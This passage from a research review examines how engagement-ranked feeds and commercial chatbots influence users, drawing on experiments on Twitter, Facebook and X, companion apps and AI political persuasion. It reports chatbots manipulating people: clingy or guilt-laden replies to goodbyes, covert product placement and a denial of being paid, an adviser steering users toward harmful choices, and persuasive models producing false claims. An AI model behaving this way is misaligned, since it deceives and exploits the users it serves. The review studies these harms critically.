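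If the second expression is negative, the user foresees a bad session and stays away, so both are zero.

Suppose that v = 2 and W = 1:

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Chance that interest survives an item (q) | Items per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

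An engineer who raises p from 0 to 0.75 sees sessions grow from 5 items to 8, while their value to the user falls from 5 to 2. Another engineer leaves p at 0 and raises q to 0.875 by finding material that stays interesting for longer. Sessions also grow to 8 items, but their value to the user rises to 8. Session length alone therefore can't show which engineer helped users. If the first engineer raises p further to 0.9, the user quits altogether, even though every earlier increase seemed to be an improvement.

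Some content is both harder to put down and more enjoyable, and showing users more of it can help them up to a point. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore don't conclude that platforms should avoid everything that hooks people. But a platform has to know which kind of content it has, and it can't learn this from session lengths.

In this model, the feed exploits an impulse the user already has. The items she sees don't affect what she wants later, as they would in a formal model of addiction. The harm is a gap between what she does and what she wants on reflection. Researchers can look for that gap by asking people about the items a feed picks for them. Changed preferences are harder to detect, because researchers have to assign people to feeds at random and measure their preferences afterwards.

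### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) looked for the gap by auditing Twitter's ranking, which in April 2023 was predicting ten kinds of engagement, from retweeting to lingering on a tweet for two minutes. The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers separately fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all of them in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet expressed and made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

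Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely ratings varied in the chronological timeline. Tweets picked by the ranking expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline (by 0.47 SD) and were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 SD each). Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (by 0.17 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD.

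Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by the ranking slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked timeline. The timeline that increased use therefore showed people political tweets they said they wanted less, as Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts when a feed appeals to impulse. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people who enjoy political arguments may not admit it in a survey, and the extra time may have gone to tweets that people did want.

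The researchers also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same, so people apparently minded it less than hostility towards their own side. The exercise could not show whether people would have welcomed civil tweets from the other side, because there were so few tweets to choose from and half of them had already been picked for engagement. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell a great deal without the timeline becoming more one-sided.

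Milli and colleagues' participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey. But Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, used a different group of volunteers and also found that the ranking amplified emotional and toxic tweets. Neither audit can show a lasting change in anyone. Milli and colleagues' participants reported their feelings about their opponents straight after reading each tweet, and those feelings may have soon faded.

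### Turning the ranking off during the 2020 election

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on the largest attempt to measure lasting change. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned consenting users in the United States to get a reverse-chronological feed or keep the default ranking from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

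People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Guess and colleagues still found no significant difference in political knowledge, polarisation over issues or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

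Of two companion experiments on Facebook, one removed reshared posts from the feed and the other cut content from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. Neither detectably changed polarisation. The average participant had been in the experiment for about a month and a half when surveyed, and Cunningham (2023) calculated that the effects on affective polarisation in all three experiments were smaller than 0.03 SD. Guess and colleagues had enough participants to detect an effect of 0.032 SD, which is very small by the usual standards of social science. The result is strong evidence against the idea that switching off the ranking would quickly make people less polarised.

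The ranking that the researchers switched off may not have been Facebook's usual one. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed during the experiment, many of them meant to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using a separate dataset of news links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and the emergency changes might account for a good part of that difference. The two figures are hard to compare because the teams defined untrustworthy content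 differently and the periods only partly overlap.

According to Beckwith (2024), in *Science publishes eLetter on 2023 study by Guess et al*, Guess and colleagues replied that the changes may limit how far their results apply to other times but do not affect their validity. They noted that their paper had described a comparison between chronological feeds and the ranking Facebook used at the time. The experiment was a sound comparison with an unusually cautious version of Facebook, but it provides less evidence about the version people used in an ordinary month. Some employees claim that Facebook later withdrew the emergency measures to increase growth.

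### Turning the ranking up, down and on

Two later experiments on X did not need the company's cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used software to re-order people's feeds as they scrolled. For ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, they moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in the feeds of 1,256 American users. Those who saw fewer such posts came to feel less negative towards the other party (The Decoder, *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*). In surveys within the feed, they also reported 4.65 points less anger (95% confidence interval 2.06 to 7.24) and 3.28 points less sadness.

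Piccardi and colleagues targeted the content most likely to cause hostility, which may be why they found an effect on affective polarisation where the 2020 experiments found none. Switching to a chronological feed changes everything at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed users less incivility but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues shows that the order of a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents within days, but not that X's own ranking had been doing so, because the researchers wrote the ranking rule they tested.

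*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active American users to the ranked "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay there for about seven weeks. Of those assigned, 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off.

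| Outcome (effects in SD) | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | −0.004 | 0.002 |

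Every effect of switching the ranked feed on is statistically significant except the one on partisanship and affective polarisation, and no effect of switching it off is significant. Of the people newly given the ranked feed, 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to whom people follow. The ranking showed fewer posts from news organisations and more from political activists, and among political posts it favoured conservative ones. People newly switched to it began following more conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would then contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. Users who switch the ranking off still follow the accounts they found through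 it. If the same thing happens on Facebook, the 2020 experiments removed the ranking after it had already had much of its effect by changing which friends and pages people followed.

This is the best evidence so far that a platform's own ranking changed what people think and what they choose to read. But it rests on only about 1,200 participants who had started on the chronological feed, and people who go out of their way to choose that feed may respond differently to a ranked one. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured traits, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in personality. The shift also seems to have occurred among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed.

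It is also unclear whether the shift was manipulation. People read posts, found some of them convincing and followed the accounts that posted them, which could be ordinary persuasion. An argument that it was manipulation would have to rest on how the feed selected posts, since few users could have known that it leaned to one side, or on the methods of the activists it promoted. The lean may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, and an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. The lean may also reflect what the owner wants, and outsiders can't distinguish between these two causes by looking at the feed.

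### Small effects or short experiments?

One reading of this evidence is that feeds have little effect on people's politics. The large 2020 experiments found almost no effect. The effects on X were around a tenth of a standard deviation, and seven weeks of ranking did not make users measurably more partisan. The evidence from people leaving platforms altogether is also weak. In a 2018 experiment, people paid to leave Facebook for a month scored 0.16 SD lower on an index of political polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues cite this as a political effect, but Cunningham points out that it depends heavily on one question, about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer significant. The experiment also found no significant effect on affective polarisation.

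The reply is that a few weeks is too short. Affective polarisation in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD over forty years, so even a powerful cause would add very little in six weeks. Cunningham notes that the 2020 experiments reduced each participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for six weeks, and left friends and family on their usual feeds. He guesses that the total effect of social media could be ten or twenty times what such an experiment measures, and says the results are consistent with social media having caused the whole rise. That last claim is hard to reconcile with his own multiplier, since an effect of 0.03 SD multiplied by ten or twenty is 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or between a quarter and a little over half of the rise.

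Randomised experiments also miss the effect of ranking on what gets posted, because they compare people who see different feeds at the same moment, and both groups' feeds draw on the same stock of posts. If BuzzFeed writes more about race because arguments get comments, or a party in Taiwan posts more negative messages to stay visible, the posts change for both groups. Guess and colleagues' participants also went on seeing posts that friends shared from ranked feeds. An experiment could capture these effects only by changing the feed for a whole community or country, which no outside researcher can do.

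But an effect that experiments can't detect isn't necessarily large. Cunningham himself concludes that social media probably didn't cause most of the rise in polarisation. The rise began about twenty years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it was steepest among the groups least likely to be online. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan material, and affective polarisation did not rise consistently in other countries with the same platforms. These arguments concern one outcome in one country over several decades. They don't rule out effects on particular opinions, such as those on X, and they provide little evidence on whether people spend hours on feeds they would rather put down.

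### Did any algorithm learn to change its users?

None of these studies shows that an algorithm learned to shift users' preferences. Milli and colleagues examined what Twitter's ranking selected and how people rated it. Guess and colleagues, and later Gauthier and colleagues, compared finished feeds, so changes in users could have come from the weights engineers chose, the material available or an owner's wishes. Piccardi and colleagues replaced part of the platform's ranking with their own. In the Facebook case, documents show that people set the weights and then learned what followed.

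Kasirzadeh and Evans's criterion for user tampering would settle whether engagement ranking has manipulated users, but applying it means retraining the ranking system as if its choices had no effect on users' later preferences. Only the company can do that on a real platform, and no company has published such a test.

Existing platforms are most likely to learn manipulation through selection between competing versions of a ranking system, which Krueger and colleagues simulated. Milli and colleagues note that platforms do test rankings against each other to find those that retain users. A company could check whether the winning version had changed people's tastes by later giving both versions' users the same neutral feed and comparing what they choose. Gauthier and colleagues did something similar from outside the company when they compared the contents of different groups' chronological feeds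 after their experiment.

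## How do chatbots built for profit influence their users?

A chatbot writes each reply for one person and can adjust the next one to how she reacts, whereas a feed can only choose among things that other people have posted. Companion apps, which offer a simulated friend, partner or confidant, make money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out that all three bring in more when users are more engaged.

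A company's incentive to keep users chatting depends on who pays for the chatbot. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for another hour of chat, and that hour uses computing time, so the company gains only if the extra chat makes her more likely to renew. If advertisers pay, every extra message gives the company another place for an advert and another clue to what the user might buy. Brian Tang and Kang Shin, computer scientists at the University of Michigan, write in Inside Retail that a request for help with an essay on the history of American fiction suggests the user is a high school student, while a request for a quick weeknight dinner suggests a working parent.

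Advertising has begun to reach the largest chatbots. Tang and Shin wrote in April 2026 that Microsoft had started running adverts in Bing Chat (now Copilot) in 2023, Google had experimented with them, and OpenAI was introducing them in ChatGPT. In late March OpenAI hired Dave Dugan, a longtime advertising executive at Meta, to lead its advertising. Meta had started using people's conversations with its AI tools to choose the adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram, so a chat can earn Meta money without containing an advert.

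OpenAI said it would not let advertising alter ChatGPT's replies. If it keeps to that, ChatGPT won't recommend a worse product because its maker has paid. But the company would still earn more from conversations that are long, revealing and close to a purchase. *Advertising in the Age of AI Conversations*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, gives the example of someone who asks about musicals in New York and then asks which ones have Sunday matinees that end before 5pm. The platform learns much more from the second question than the first, so it has to decide when to show an advert as well as which one. A chatbot trained to increase advertising revenue could therefore have an incentive to ask unnecessary questions that get people to reveal more, even if no advert appeared in its replies.

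### Choosing the reply that keeps people talking

Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, published an early account of optimising a chatbot directly for engagement, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary conversational data had made its replies bland. They then trained a reward model on up to 24 million of the chatbot's replies to real users.

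The researchers trained their reward models mainly on what users did after each reply. In one version, they labelled the last reply in a conversation a failure and all the earlier ones successes. In another, they labelled a reply a failure if the user pressed a button to get a different one. They also tried star ratings, but 84% were the maximum of four stars, and reward models trained on them lengthened conversations by less than 10%.

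In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's parameters didn't change, so it learned no new tactics, but this selection can make a rare tactic common. Suppose one draft in ten ends with a hook, such as a promise to reveal a secret, and the reward model always scores drafts with a hook above those without. The user then sees a hook whenever at least one of the four drafts has one, which happens 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, of the time. With sixteen drafts, it would be about 81%. Irvine and colleagues found that sixteen drafts lengthened conversations more than four did, but they kept to four because of the cost and delay.

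They compared three reward models over thirty days, each with its own group of new users. The table shows the changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

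The paper also reports gains in conversation length of up to 70%. But the reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring users back, which fits Kleinberg and colleagues' argument that a longer session may be worth less to the user. Retention is probably a better guide to whether people liked the chatbot, although people also return to things they depend on.

The first label usually counts a polite goodbye as a failure, even if the user welcomed it, because a goodbye tends to be the last reply in a conversation. It also counts a reply that stops someone from leaving as a success. The training data could therefore favour a chatbot that discourages users from leaving, even if nobody at the company wanted one.

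The company's testing procedure could add to this effect. Irvine and colleagues usually tested a reward model on conversation length first, and ran the month-long retention test if the model beat the previous best. Krueger and colleagues simulated this kind of selection between versions, which can favour slower effects on users even though each reward model looks only a message or two ahead.

Irvine and colleagues optimised a chatbot to keep real users talking, and the users stayed longer. It is unknown whether the chatbot manipulated them, because the study measured how long they stayed and did not classify the replies that kept them there. The reward model may have selected guilt trips or better stories.

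### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues classified chatbots' replies to users who were trying to leave. In three sets of real conversations, users said goodbye in between 11.5% and 23.2% of them, and the share could exceed half among the longest conversations.

The researchers then tested six companion apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the user. After four exchanges they sent a stock farewell and recorded the answer, 200 times for each app. Two of them independently judged whether each answer was emotionally manipulative. They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's answers, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found none in the answers from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. Their reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to about 31%. The most common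 tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In about 13% of the manipulative answers, the chatbot wrote as though the user could not leave without its permission.

To test whether such answers work, the researchers built a companion chatbot and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for fifteen minutes. Each participant then said goodbye, received one of six scripted answers, and could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

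| Answer to the goodbye | Average time before leaving (seconds) | Messages sent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complaining that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
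| Claiming to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral farewell. The hint was the most effective. It gained only 82 seconds on average, but an app can use it at every goodbye. It worked by making people curious. In a third experiment, people who got the hint were more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more. The hint also worked about equally well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it does not seem to need an established relationship. Guilt explained none of the extra engagement, though it might matter more to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

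With the other tactics, much of the extra activity came from people who were still trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants replied to the chatbot's attempt to keep them. In three-quarters of these, participants repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely, as if to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. Others were annoyed, and anger led people to write more without staying longer. After the first experiment, some participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot had been "clingy" or "possessive".

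The last column of the table suggests that this annoyance would only partly deter companies from using these tactics, even though an app that drives people away loses money. Pretended restraint and declarations of need made people much more willing to quit. The hint, which kept them longest, made no significant difference, although participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tried all five tactics and kept whatever improved retention would probably drop the guilt trips and keep the hint.

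### Where the clingy replies come from

The researchers chose the manipulative answers in the experiments, but the audit of the apps recorded only what the chatbots wrote, which could have several explanations. Designers may have instructed the chatbots to discourage people from leaving. Training on engagement may have favoured clingy replies, as training on Chai's first label would. The underlying language models may be imitating romantic fiction, in which characters often beg each other to stay. Users create the characters on Character.ai, so some user may have asked for a possessive boyfriend.

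De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's clean record as a sign that a company's aims affect how its chatbot behaves. That is plausible, but Flourish is a single app, and it may also differ from the others in its language model and instructions. Chai had published its method for maximising engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. This is some evidence against the idea that training on engagement is to blame, although Chai's system may have changed a good deal in two years.

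The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, published a broader study of chatbot design, *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026). The study looks for dark patterns, which are design choices that deceive or manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box or a confusing cancellation page. According to a summary from the Social Science Research Council, the researchers started with patterns already documented in other technology and asked how these might carry over to chatbots, particularly those meant for social or emotional use. Developments Today's *Researchers argue chatbot manipulation deserves its own design vocabulary* reports 37 patterns and says the systems examined included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Replika and Character.AI.

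The study covers emotional appeals that keep people paying and handing over data as well as chatting, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots*. Joshi and colleagues trace the risks partly to the underlying models and partly to the design of the interface and the interactions. This distinction matters because a company can redesign a cancellation page without retraining a model, but behavior the model learned in training may survive a redesign. A taxonomy can't show how common each pattern is, and De Freitas and colleagues' audit provides figures for only one moment in a conversation.

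### Adverts woven into the answer

OpenAI's commitment rules out putting adverts inside answers, which Tang, Sun and colleagues tested in *GenAI Advertising* (2024), later published in a journal as *Ads That Talk Back*. The researchers built software that sorted each request into a topic, inferred a profile of the user from the chat, randomly picked one of ten products for that topic, and told the chatbot to include it subtly in its answer. Someone who asked for a diet and exercise plan might get a recommendation for a specific calorie-tracking app. Someone who asked for code for a personal website might get code containing a placeholder link to LinkedIn.

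The 179 participants believed they were assessing a chatbot's personality. They used either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, with no adverts, unlabelled adverts, or adverts with a small "Sponsored" link beneath the answer, making six groups of about thirty people. Between 67% and 88% of those who got adverts noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. The label didn't help much, since only 51.7% of participants noticed it. Tang and Shin say that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, requires such labels, so a company could comply even if about half its users missed the label. One participant reported asking the chatbot whether it was being paid to advertise and being told it wasn't.

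With GPT-4o, people who got unlabelled adverts rated the chatbot as more helpful and credible than people who got none. They also viewed the products 19.1% more positively than any other group did. People responded badly to the adverts with GPT-3.5, and one participant called the chatbot "more of a salesperson". In a test of conversational quality judged by another language model, a smaller version of GPT-4o scored lower in every category when it carried adverts. If the same is true of the full model, users preferred slightly worse answers, and a company that relied on their ratings would not have noticed the drop in quality.

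The evidence that the adverts changed what people would buy is weaker. Nobody bought anything in the experiment, and only seven participants clicked on any link. Tang and Shin write that the adverts influenced people's choices about products, but this rests on what participants said about their own reactions. Twenty-one people said they would follow the chatbot's suggestions in real life, but some of them had used the version without adverts, so that figure measures trust in chatbots more than the effect of the adverts. However, the software put an advert into every answer where one was remotely relevant, and a company that did so less often might be harder to detect.

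The tactic came entirely from the researchers, who rewrote their instructions many times until the chatbot placed products subtly. The chatbot was not rewarded for sales during training.

### An adviser with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to take advice from one of three versions of GPT-4o, either on purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or on emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had one good choice and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a probable scam, a product over budget and a cheap product with costly subscription fees. The harmful responses to an emotional problem were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

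A neutral version of the chatbot had instructions to serve the user. A second, manipulative version had one of the harmful choices as a secret target. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for winning the user over to the target, 50 for another harmful choice and none for the good one. The third version had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. All three had information about the participant's personality traits. The points were only text in the instructions, and the researchers did not use them to train the model. They gave the second version a goal but no tactics, so it had to come up with its own, presumably from what it had already learned about people from text.

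Participants rated all four choices before the conversation and again after at least ten turns. Compared with the neutral version, the manipulative one multiplied the odds that a person rated the secret target above the good choice by 5.24 for purchases and 5.52 for emotional problems. If 20% of people would have preferred the target after neutral advice, multiplying the odds by 5.24 would raise that to about 57%.

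These effects are large, but the setting made them easy to produce. The problems were imaginary and the products had no brand names, so participants couldn't look them up or draw on experience, and they lost nothing by choosing badly. But the experiment may also understate the danger, because the researchers excluded people with reported physical or mental health conditions, who may be more vulnerable to bad advice about their emotions. People who talked to the neutral version also shifted somewhat in the wrong direction, which the researchers suggest may reflect biases in the model.

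With the list of tactics, the odds rose by a factor of 7.96 for purchases and 5.71 for emotional problems, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the list made a difference overall. A few lines of instructions to an ordinary chatbot might therefore be enough for a company to steer its customers, without hiring psychologists or training a special model. The customers would have no way to read those instructions.

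## How far can AI systems change political opinions?

A chatbot that can steer someone towards an overpriced fitness tracker can also steer them towards a political candidate. Campaigns want votes, interest groups want support for a law or donations to a cause, and a government may want to stir up unrest in a rival country. The companies that own popular chatbots are better placed to influence people than any of these groups, because voters already ask the chatbots political questions. The companies behind the most popular chatbots have tried to make them appear neutral. But Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, point out that other chatbots are openly meant to reflect their owners' views, including Grok, which is built into Elon Musk's X.

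These motives are old, but AI makes each conversation much cheaper. A human canvasser can talk to only one voter at a time, while the chatbots described in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what each voter cares about. Conversation also persuades better than a written argument. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a 200-word argument written by GPT-4.5 moved readers' opinions by 6.9 points on a 100-point scale. People who instead discussed an issue with the same model moved 3.6 points more than the readers did.

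### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

That comparison was a small part of a study in *Science*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and rated the statement again. The models argued for 707 positions, balanced between left and right. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants had to stay for only two turns to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Across all the versions tested, a conversation moved people an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position.

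The researchers varied the model, its training, its instructions and what it knew about the participant:

| What changed | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A reward model for persuasion, added to open models | 2.32 |
| The same, added to commercial models | 0.63 |
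| An instruction to give facts and evidence, instead of only "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |

Larger models were clearly more persuasive among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, but size was a poor predictor of persuasiveness among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), which are both thought to be considerably larger. It was also more persuasive than the earlier GPT-4o, which is thought to be the same size. That difference probably comes from post-training, in which developers shape how a model behaves after it has learned from text.

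Hackenburg and colleagues also post-trained models to persuade. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's mind. They then used it to choose each reply from at least twelve drafts, much as Chai had done to keep its users talking. Choosing replies this way raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group that wants to persuade people therefore doesn't need a huge budget and can avoid the safeguards companies put on their own models. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no clear difference.

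The researchers also tried eight persuasion strategies, and telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on long and sympathetic listening, did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across conditions.

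### More claims, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not. But most of the changes that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

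A chatbot that combined the best model, training, instructions and personal data in the study would move people an estimated 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they had disagreed with it at the start. It would make an estimated 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims per conversation, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

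The false claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, since the share of false claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence is that, across all the conversations, the number of false claims made no detectable difference to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). A plausible explanation for the false claims is that a model told to produce more and more facts runs out of good ones. If so, a campaign could spread falsehoods unintentionally, just by asking for a persuasive chatbot.

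### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published on the same day, tested chatbots on voters in real elections. Before the 2024 presidential election in the United States, 2,306 people chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The median conversation lasted about six minutes. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

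CBS News reports that in conversations about policy, a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About one in ten participants in those two countries, and one in 25 in the United States, said they had switched to the candidate the chatbot supported.

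Vargiu and Nai, political communication researchers at the University of Amsterdam, reviewed both papers in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). They report that Lin and colleagues also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and that the shift reached double digits. About a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained after a month. Conversations about policy were more persuasive than conversations about a candidate's personality, and supplying facts was again among the best predictors of success. In all three countries, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning candidates, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

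The differences between these effects fit research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found that voters are easier to persuade about candidates they know less about. Most Americans had known Trump for years by 2024, while probably few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics policy. If that explanation is right, chatbots would have more influence in a race for a local transport board than in a presidential election.

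### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with expert humans in four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. In three of the experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy questions. The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were instructed to supply information.

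The human side included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

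| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, and the other rows use the AI's average over three experiments. Coaching did not significantly improve the debaters. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

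The AI's advantage came from its writing speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Campaigns, however, have no reason to slow their chatbots down.

Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. How often they felt their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with its share of inaccurate claims.

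Whether this counts as manipulation depends on why more claims persuade people, and Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't separate three explanations. Each claim may add a little weight, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Either would be ordinary persuasion, at least if the claims were true. But people may also treat many arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them, and a chatbot that persuaded them that way would be exploiting a weakness in their reasoning. Some evidence points against this last explanation, because opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade quickly, and the AI's effects lasted at least as well as those of the human persuaders.

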